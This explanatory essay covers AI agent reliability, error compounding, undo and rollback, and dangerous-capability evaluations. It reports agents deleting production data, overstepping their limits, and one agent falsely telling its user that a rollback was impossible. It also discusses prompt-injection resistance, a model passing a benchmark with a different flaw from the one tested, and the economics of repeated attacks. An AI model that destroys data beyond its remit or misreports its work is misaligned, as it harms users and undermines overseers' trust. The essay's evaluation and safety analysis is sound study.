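Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when models answered without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When the researchers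 inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, accuracy fell further, and larger models were just as vulnerable.

Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, although they too write one token at a time. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, while the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. By LeCun's formula, a 50% success rate over 2,100 steps implies an error rate of about one in 3,000 per step. Sinha and colleagues also point out that the formula supports optimism about long tasks, because cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% lets a model handle tasks about ten times as long.

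### A million steps without an error

A system can also correct errors before it acts on them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, called a model separately for each move and gave it only the information needed for that move. It discarded answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, sampled until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and then made that move.

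If the model is right with probability p and all its errors are the same wrong move, the right move wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and there is no voting, its chance of finishing a million moves without an error is practically zero. Requiring the chosen move to lead by three votes raises that chance to 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake, using fairly small models that do not reason at length.

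This method needs no reset, because the voting takes place before each move. But it needs a task already divided into small steps, and at each step the right answer must be more common than any wrong one. The puzzle's rules also determine exactly what each move will do. An agent negotiating a contract could vote on its next sentence, but if most of its samples misjudged the other side, more votes would only make it more likely to choose the wrong sentence.

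The exponential formula therefore describes permanent actions better than it describes tokens. Claude could write 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem only because Lean caught the errors and the agents tried again. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens and then takes five permanent actions, each right 99% of the time, it gets all five right about 95% of the time, however many mistakes it corrected while writing.

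### Failure rates on longer tasks

Agents' success rates on real tasks do not fit a simple exponential decline with task length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the task length, in human working time, at which an agent's success rate falls to a given level. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. If so, the task length for 80% success would be about a third of the length for 50%. METR found that it was between a sixth and a quarter.

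In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that the curves cannot show this. If tasks of every length include some that suit the agent and some that don't, the average curve flattens even when the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. A mixture of easy and hard problems likewise produces the power laws in repeated sampling.

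Zhao then ran four experiments with two open models, using a task in which each step could be checked. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. At least for these models, a longer task can therefore make each step harder as well as adding steps.

### Benchmarks that require repeated success

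In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k, a second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy. *CAST* (2026) describes the retail part as 115 tasks with 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. Yao and colleagues explain that the benchmark compares the database at the end of a task with the correct version. An agent that should have cancelled an order therefore fails whether it does nothing or cancels another customer's order. Pass^k measures how often an agent fails, but not how much harm its failures cause.

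GPT-4o's 25% on eight retail attempts is now an old result, and the benchmark has successors. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as in real technical support. τ-trait varies the customers' personalities, adds telehealth, and also uses pass^k.

For their 2026 comparison, Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To measure consistency, they ran each task five times and scored it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. By this strict measure, consistency remained low even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent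 as larger ones. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, whose research tasks are more open-ended.

A language model also checked the records of each run for harmful actions. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Ruinous errors may therefore be falling faster than ordinary unreliability.

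Zhao cites fits to METR's repeated runs that compare the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding once with the length at which it has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. The second length is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant. The failures are instead concentrated in particular tasks, as in τ-bench.

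### Engineering substitutes for a reset

Engineers have several ways to imitate a reset or to do without one:

| Substitute | How it works | What it fails to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent works on an isolated copy | Links to real files and services, and other people's reactions |
| Snapshot | The system saves the current state and can restore it | Other people's later work, and anything outside the saved state |
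| Dry run | A tool lists its changes without making them | The consequences of the changes, and anything that happens before the real run |
| Simulator | Software imitates a customer, machine or market | Whatever its builders left out or got wrong |
| Transaction | A database applies a group of changes together or not at all | A way back once the changes are final, or any control over effects outside the database |
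| Human approval | A person confirms the final step | Any way back if the person misses the error |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action completely. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. For example, sending a message cannot be completely undone once someone has read it, even though a backup can restore a deleted message.

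The experiments show that undoing an action can itself cause damage. In one, an agent edited a file and somebody else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the earlier snapshot erased the other person's work every time. Merging the versions preserved it, but when both edits were on the same line, the merging procedure stopped and left the file unchanged. In another, an agent created a database table and somebody else added a row. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also destroyed the row. A test of transactions failed because the tool made each update final before it reported back, so a later command to cancel the update had no effect.

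A sandbox protects real files only if it is isolated from them. In September 2026 the coding agent Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions were to change only a test copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, blames a Windows directory junction, a folder that links to another folder. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* also treats the incident as an allegation. Simulators have the opposite problem, since they are cut off from real-world facts. Almost half of the airline tasks in one simulator, τ-bench, were faulty.

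Requiring approval before a final step moves the burden to people. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Their preferred rule would have caused 1,904 interruptions in 1,209 ordinary runs, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without one. People who face that many requests may start approving them without reading. In runs where an attacker had planted instructions, the rule would have paused all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify, compared with 18 for a rule that required approval before every change. It would have paused the other 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. Nobody actually approved or refused anything in the study, so it does not show how many errors people would catch.

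### Undo for language-model agents

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's memory from the state of the world. Software can always reset the memory by cutting the agent's text back to an earlier point, but whether it can restore the world depends on what the agent did.

An agent can return to an earlier state and still keep what it learned from a failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for abandoning a bad approach. The agent states its reason, and the system rolls it back with a lesson about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together while keeping a memory of earlier attempts. As with Nvidia's GenCorrect, attempts informed by earlier ones can do better than the pass@k formula predicts if the lessons are right.

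Restoring an agent's memory without restoring the world creates a new risk that the agent will repeat an action. For example, an agent that returns to a point before it made a payment may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system, ACRFence, that guards against this by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects. Such protection is uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that rollback is the rarest capability among these agents and that systems that can reverse outside effects, such as payments, are rarer still.

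Other research tries to predict which actions are reversible. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), which Waghmare and Sufi cite as a forerunner, a learning agent practises both its task and returning to its starting state. It stops when it predicts that it could not return. The agent learns to make these predictions from experience, so it can still make permanent mistakes while it learns.

For language-model agents, Waghmare and Sufi instead listed 536 tools and rated how hard each one's effects are to undo. They rated 62% as having no outside effect and 21% as irreversible. These ratings are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI model, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved towards "harder to undo". A tool's name may not be enough to tell whether its effects can be undone. When the researchers reopened a closed browser tab, the unsaved text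 in a plain form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

### What agents have destroyed

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the coding company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, as Vanlightly recounts. Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, according to The Stack. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then separated development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

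In a similar case on 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted the semester's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that Baude got them back only through Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

Some losses caused by AI agents were permanent. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. Another agent, which had access to a production server, reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, and the show cannot air, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

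These cases prove that r is above zero, but they are not enough to estimate its size because nobody has published how many comparable sessions ended without harm. They also show that an independent backup can reduce a seemingly permanent loss to a few hours' delay.

### Copies and separate targets

People can rehearse many consequential tasks before making an attempt that cannot be undone. For example, an engineer who has to move a company's database to a new system can let an agent practise on a copy. Suppose the agent succeeds on only 5% of its attempts but can repeat the rehearsal until it has a procedure that works. If a procedure that works on the copy also works on the real database 95% of the time, the one real attempt has a 95% chance of success. The result then depends on how closely the rehearsal matches the real task, and a close match is easier to arrange for a database than for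 a peace negotiation.

Some tasks also offer many separate targets. A startup may get only one meeting with each investor, but it needs only one to agree. If each target allows one attempt with a 50% chance of success, the chance of succeeding with at least one of ten independent targets is 99.9%. The same calculation applies to an attacker who needs only one victim. It doesn't apply when a mistake with one target lowers the chance of success with the others, as when investors tell each other that a founder misled one of them.

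## Dangerous tasks with and without a cheap test

Repeated attempts can make an unreliable model useful to an attacker, just as they can make one useful to a programmer. How much they help depends on whether the attacker can tell success from failure, how long that takes, what it costs, and whether a failed attempt alerts anyone or rules out another. Dangerous fields differ widely on all four points:

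| Task | Can the attacker check success? | How fast? | At what cost? | What does a failure do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a cipher | Yes, by attacking a key of their own, if the attack is quick enough to run | Hours | Computer time | Nothing |
| Attacking a private copy of a program | Yes, the program crashes or runs the attacker's code | Seconds or minutes | Computer time | Nothing |
| Breaking into a live network | Mostly, since access confirms itself | Hours or days | Computer time and the risk of discovery | May alert defenders, who can shut the attacker out |
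| Developing a biological weapon | Only through laboratory work, for which prediction is a partial substitute | Weeks or months | Equipment, materials and skilled people | Uses up materials, and may injure someone or attract attention |
| Mass persuasion | Clicks, yes; changed beliefs, only roughly | Hours for clicks, months for votes | Little for clicks, a lot for reliable surveys | Usually nothing, though exposure can discredit a campaign |
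| A long political or military plan | Only by carrying it out | Months or years | Often everything the planner has | Warns opponents and may end the attempt |

### Private copies and live networks

An attacker can download most widely used software and make thousands of failed attacks on the copy without anyone noticing. In a similar test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model received the source code of a widely used browser, and the experts supervising it could not give it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts then found that its copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the released version. Adapting the attack to the released version took another 12 hours.

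Benchmarks need a stricter check than attackers do. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from its training, and succeeded with that. This invalidates the measurement, because the test was about the first flaw, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked.

Live networks are harder to practise on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests complete attacks on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

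In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest cyber range in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing this network, and did not plant any way into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

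The models started with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows computers. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve successes in 12 runs cannot come from picking the best of many attempts. A model with a success rate below 78% would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time. The April result was different. A model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but almost no chance of succeeding in all ten.

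Several conditions made the December test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. An error in setting up a router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outer machines.

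Other differences could help or hinder an attacker. The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems found in most organisations. AISI also noted that more computation, better surrounding software or a human guide might improve the models' results.

### What defenders change

The absence of defenders matters a great deal for repeated attempts, because a failed attempt then costs only the price of running the model, which can be very low. The Decoder reports that an attempt on a range with a budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but only $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. If DeepSeek had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts would be 97%. But if each attempt also carried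 a 5% risk of getting the attacker shut out for good, that chance would fall to about 50%, by the formula for attempts that can end in ruin.

An attacker's risk of being shut out varies widely between organisations. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of simulated attacks on a government services body and a water company. Staff at the water company caught the first piece of malicious software and took affected machines offline within 2 to 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). Nobody at the government body responded, because thousands of false alarms had made the real ones hard to notice.

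Accounts differ on how much the quick response achieved. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the response stopped the attempts from going further, while IntelFusions says the attackers reached the most sensitive systems at both organisations. Either way, an organisation that ignores its alerts gives an attacker conditions close to those in AISI's test.

Well-protected targets are still hard to attack. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category. OpenAI's own success against a hardened browser came in a different test, which allowed web access and up to 64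 sub-agents.

### HAWK and the cost of checking a cipher

Attackers have an even better test in cryptography than in software. They can create a key, hide it from the attacking program, and see whether the program recovers it.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, used to prove who sent a message and designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Claude Mythos Preview did most of the work, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this type of cryptography. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

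The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The published program takes about three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anyone with such a server can check the attack in an afternoon without understanding the mathematics. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, so checking the attack on them still depends on reasoning. Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, also reports the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

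Anthropic's second result is an attack that nobody can test by running it. Claude found a faster way to break a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but the attack would need 2^105 chosen messages, far more than anyone could ever collect. Claude discovered the improvement in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The two discoveries took about the same amount of computation. Anthropic's researchers say they have spent the vast majority of their time in recent months verifying Claude's results, so checking may already be slower than finding in this field.

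Neither result endangers anyone today, because no product uses HAWK or the weakened AES.

### Biology and the laboratory

A biological design has to work in living cells, and only laboratory work can ultimately show whether it does. OpenAI considers laboratory skill, including the practical knowledge of how to work out why an experiment failed, one of the main bottlenecks for a novice.

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between helping someone to reproduce a known threat and helping to create a new one. The two tasks differ partly in how easily the work can be checked. Other people have already tested known threats, and their results can be used to check an attempt to reproduce one, although a novice would still have to carry out the work. No such results exist for a new threat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives this as part of its reason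 for judging that the model falls short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, since the model cannot replace the rare experts whose judgement guides such "difficult-to-verify research". OpenAI likewise placed GPT-6 Astra below its threshold for novel threats, but applies its safeguards for known ones.

Without a laboratory, only someone who knows the subject can check a plan for a dangerous task. Anthropic had experts and less specialised researchers try to develop dangerous scenarios with the model. The model produced overly optimistic plans, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch its errors, while others tended to build on them. Users who most need the model's help because they lack expertise are therefore also the least able to check its answers.

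Another exercise gives some reason to doubt how long this barrier will last. Five small teams used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Specialists scored slightly higher than general biologists, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from which group. However, the graders judged written plans, and nobody tested whether any would work.

### Prediction as a cheaper test

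Software that predicts the result of an experiment can reduce the number of experiments needed. If one in 1,000 designs for a gene-therapy protein works, a laboratory testing designs at random would need about 1,000 tests for each success. A prediction program that keeps 80% of the working designs and 10% of the others would reduce this to about 126 tests, although more than 99% of the designs it keeps would still fail.

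OpenAI and Anthropic both test models on predictions about AAV, a harmless virus used to carry genes in medical treatments. In OpenAI's version, the model received laboratory measurements for 5,000 variants and predicted the results for another 1,100. GPT-6 Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the real measurements, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. This was below the 0.6 that OpenAI had set as the level of concern, but above the 0.288 scored by a simple use of an existing protein model. The predictions were informative, but they depended on thousands of physical experiments. Anthropic describes its own AAV test as an early indicator of whether a model could filter variants before experiments.

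Prediction programs can also give high scores to designs that would fail in practice. OpenAI retired a DNA design test because another program judged the designs without laboratory confirmation. A higher score might mean that the model had become better at biology, or that it had learned to copy the scoring program's mistakes. Anthropic found that the grading in one of its automated biology tests could reject valid answers and accept designs that would not work in living cells.

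Confident predictions of protein binding can be unreliable, as a retired OpenAI test shows. Each question offered five candidate proteins that a leading prediction program had rated highly, but only one bound to its target in the laboratory. Anyone relying on the program alone could not have told the candidates apart. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so 20% is not the usual precision of such programs.

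Automated laboratories can run many experiments with little human labour, but they cannot make cells grow much faster, and they still need materials and maintenance. If the laboratory is rented, its operator can also refuse the work or report it. Automation therefore seems likely to help a well-funded group with its own laboratory more than a person working alone.

### Persuasion and long plans

Someone trying to change millions of minds can count clicks and replies within hours, but these are a poor measure of persuasion because people also click on things they find ridiculous. Asking people is unreliable too, since few accurately report why they changed their vote.

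Reliable tests of persuasion need very large groups. Suppose a message shifts support for a candidate from 50% to 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this in a standard experiment, a researcher would need to survey about 39,000 people who saw the message and 39,000 who did not. Comparing 100 messages would take millions of participants. A one-point change could still decide a close election, so a campaign may have a real effect that its organisers can never confirm.

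Simulated people, played by language models, are much cheaper to test on than real people, though a message that persuades them may not persuade real voters. Anthropic uses them to test whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and its targets are simulated.

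Plans for a coup or a war can't be tested with a comparable experiment. A planner can run war games, but the results depend on the designers' assumptions about how soldiers, allies and opponents will behave. The real attempt happens once, against people trying to make it fail.

### How safety evaluations count attempts

Evaluators ask whether a model could ever help cause serious harm and whether it would do so reliably. Pass@k suits the first question if the attacker can recognise success and try again. Pass^k suits the second, which matters more if the attacker gets only one chance or needs many steps to go right.

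In its cyber tests, OpenAI often scores models on the best of several attempts. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, OpenAI ran five attempts at each flaw and gave full marks if any one succeeded completely. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how a program functions without its source code, OpenAI reported both pass@1 and pass@4. On pass@4, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%.

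Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on a set of long attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds that GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, compared with six for its predecessor. The nine-in-ten figure is a better guide to what a patient attacker could do without defenders present, while the 59% average is a better guide to what would happen on a single try.

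Anthropic more often reports averages. On a set of security puzzles, it reported pass@1 using 10 attempts per puzzle for Claude Mythos Preview and 30 for three other models, according to the notes in *Cybench*. In a test of RNA design and prediction, it ran eight attempts and compared the mean with the scores of 57 human participants. One attempt by Claude Mythos 5.1 beat the best human at prediction, but Anthropic's benchmark uses the mean. If users can measure which attempt is best, as they often can in prediction, the mean understates what they can get from the model.

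AISI publishes the number of successes and attempts on its ranges, which lets readers estimate either score. It also estimates the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time, which comes closer to measuring dependability. In February 2026 it found that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

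For safeguards, the roles of the two scores are reversed, because an attacker needs only one harmful answer while the model has to refuse every time. OpenAI counts a model as successful against n attempts to break its safeguards only if it resists all n, which is pass^n from the defender's side. For attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, it instead reports the average share resisted, which rose from 96.23% for an older model to 99.79% for a newer one. If attacks were independent and equally difficult, the older model would resist 100 in a row 2% of the time and the newer one 81%. The newer model would resist 1,000 in a row 12% of the time.

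A few failed attempts give limited reassurance. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time. OpenAI therefore calls its evaluations a lower bound on what a model could do. In some biology tests, it also counts refusals as correct answers, since the model might have been able to answer the questions it refused. On one test, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold for concern.

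### How much protection a missing test gives

If an attacker can't check the answers, producing more of them does not help much. Physical tests can check them, but each test takes time and may expose the attacker. A 1% risk of exposure per test becomes a risk of about 63% over 100 tests. This is a good reason to think repeated sampling raises the danger much faster in computer security than in the development of new biological weapons.

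The lack of a verifier hinders an attacker only if the model is unreliable. If half of its answers in some dangerous field were right on the first attempt, an attacker could do without a verifier. Whether training on checkable tasks can produce that kind of skill on tasks that are hard to check therefore matters for safety as well as for forecasts of progress. Some attackers may also care little about failure and act on a plan that will probably fail, whereas a hospital would not use a treatment with those odds.

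Attackers can also test their attempts on real targets. A fraudster who writes to a million people doesn't need to know in advance who will believe the message, because the victims identify themselves by replying. If one person in 10,000 replies, the fraudster has 100 victims. Similarly, an attacker who targets many computer networks may need to break into only one. At $168 per target, attempts against 300 networks would cost about $50,000, though the $168 figure comes from a simulation with no defenders.

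Making many attempts works best for crimes with many interchangeable victims, and less well if companies share details of an attack and install the same fix. It is little help to someone who wants to break into a particular bank or overthrow a particular government, or to someone whose every attempt requires months of laboratory work.

Defenders can also use a test that is easy to run. OpenAI reported the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found in the browser and operating system to their maintainers, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, a month before publishing it. HAWK was not yet in use, so nobody had to replace it. Software that millions of people have installed is harder to protect, because an attacker needs only one working attack while the repair has to reach every machine.

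## Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones

AI models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Much of the work people want to hand over, such as choosing a research project or advising a client, can't be checked automatically. If training on checkable tasks also makes a model better at uncheckable ones, a proof of a famous conjecture is a sign of what to expect in other fields. Otherwise, scores in mathematics and programming overstate the models' general capability.

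### Verifier's law

In the essay on the asymmetry of verification, Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make a task suitable for training:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
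- The check can rank solutions from worse to better.

Training adjusts a model slightly after each batch of marked attempts, so the model learns more when marking is fast and accurate. A check that takes one second gives 86,400 results a day on a single machine, while a trial of a new diet gives one result after several years. Wei therefore expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. In a talk summarised in *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, Wei concluded that there would be no single "fast takeoff", because rates of improvement vary widely between tasks.

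Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular. Hard-to-check tasks therefore have few benchmarks, and benchmark results can't show how quickly AI has improved at them. The law is also hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and anyone can say that a checkable task AI fails at was not yet possible. It also doesn't settle whether progress on checkable tasks transfers to uncheckable ones, since it concerns training on a task directly.

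A commenter on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that if ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual work, training on experimental results and proofs won't produce a good AI scientist unless it happens to improve conceptual work too. The commenter adds that companies would then have a commercial reason to train models in conceptual work by other means.

### How skills could carry over

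A model that has learned in mathematics to try a simple case, notice a contradiction and go back might do the same with a legal argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that developers first worked on reasoning models using school mathematics and simple programming, and that the models are now useful in many other fields. This suggests that such skills carry over, but developers can also train models on those other fields, so it doesn't show how much of the wider usefulness came from mathematics.

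The olympiad results are similarly ambiguous. In early 2025, models that did well on final answers failed at full proofs, so their skill had not carried over even to a closely related task. Some of the improvement since then may be transfer, but computers can now grade proofs too. In software, METR's maintainers accepted more patches from newer models, although acceptance seemed to rise more slowly than test scores.

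People can also avoid relying on transfer by making vague tasks checkable. They can write a rubric, or list of criteria, and have a second model judge each answer against it. For a medical answer, the criteria might include asking about other medicines and naming the symptoms that need urgent care. They can also divide a task into parts and test the parts that have clear answers. Both methods work only to the extent that the criteria or parts represent the whole task, and a medical answer could meet every criterion and still miss the diagnosis.

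### Learned verifiers for long tasks

Judging a long piece of work is harder than judging a short answer because the judge has to follow hundreds of steps. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves an ordinary language model's judgments without further training. A model used as a judge typically outputs its most probable score. The paper's method instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

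Suppose a judge thinks one attempt has a 60% chance of deserving 15 out of 20 and a 40% chance of deserving 10, while another has a 60% chance of deserving 15 and a 40% chance of deserving 18. A typical judge reports the most likely score, which is 15 for both. Averaging the possible scores gives 13 and 16.2, which ranks the second attempt higher. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer, the typical method gave equal scores to 27% of pairs.

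The researchers measured how often the judge scored the successful attempt higher in pairs where the other had failed. Finer scoring raised this from 73.1% to 77.5%, and repeating the judgment 16 times raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three separate criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them. Even with these changes, the judge chose wrongly in more than one pair in five.

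The method solved 86.5% of the benchmark's tasks when used to select among attempts, the best result reported at the time. An oracle choosing from the attempts of every system on the leaderboard would have solved 98.9%. If the two pools of attempts are comparable, at least one system had produced a correct attempt for most of the tasks that the method failed.

A learned verifier can also supply the reward in training. In a simulated robotics test, training with this reward was about 1.8 times as efficient as training with one that recorded only success or failure. On the MATH problems, which already have an exact check, it was only about 1.1 times as efficient.

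These experiments were possible because Terminal-Bench has tests that show which attempts succeeded. The same judge can score business plans, but without an independent check nobody can tell whether it picks the better plan 78% of the time or 55%.

### AI researchers with a score to improve

AI safety research includes both checkable and uncheckable work. Researchers can measure how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion, but it is much harder to measure whether a research programme is addressing the right danger.

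In an early experiment, AI agents looked for ways to train a model without correct labels that would work as well as training with them. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap between the two after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The problem matters because people may one day have to train AI on tasks they can't grade. In this experiment, though, the agents had a clear score to improve because the experimenters had the correct labels.

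Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended this approach to ten failures, including deception, privacy violations and confident answers that hide uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
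2. A second model reads the code and rejects it if it uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trains a small open model with the method for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly fallen.
5. The agents see the result and try again.

The best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 96% for reward hacking, with the other failures in between. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains largely held up when another AI model tested the trained models in improvised conversations, and when the methods were used on models up to 4.7 times larger.

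This is evidence of transfer, since the agents improved behaviour they had not been scored on. But that behaviour was also measurable, and the transfer depended on using a variety of benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve results on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Someone who reduces "honesty" to one test should therefore expect a model that does better on that test, but not necessarily one that is more honest in general.

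The agents also beat 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents found a better method for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

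The comparison is uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 equally good methods each had a true score of 50%, and random error typically moved scores by three points, the highest would come out at about 58%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and see the result as support for having people choose what to measure and agents search for methods.

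Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. This suggests that an experienced researcher's judgment about what to try adds little on a well-defined problem with hundreds of quick trials, though it may still add a great deal on problems where each trial takes months.

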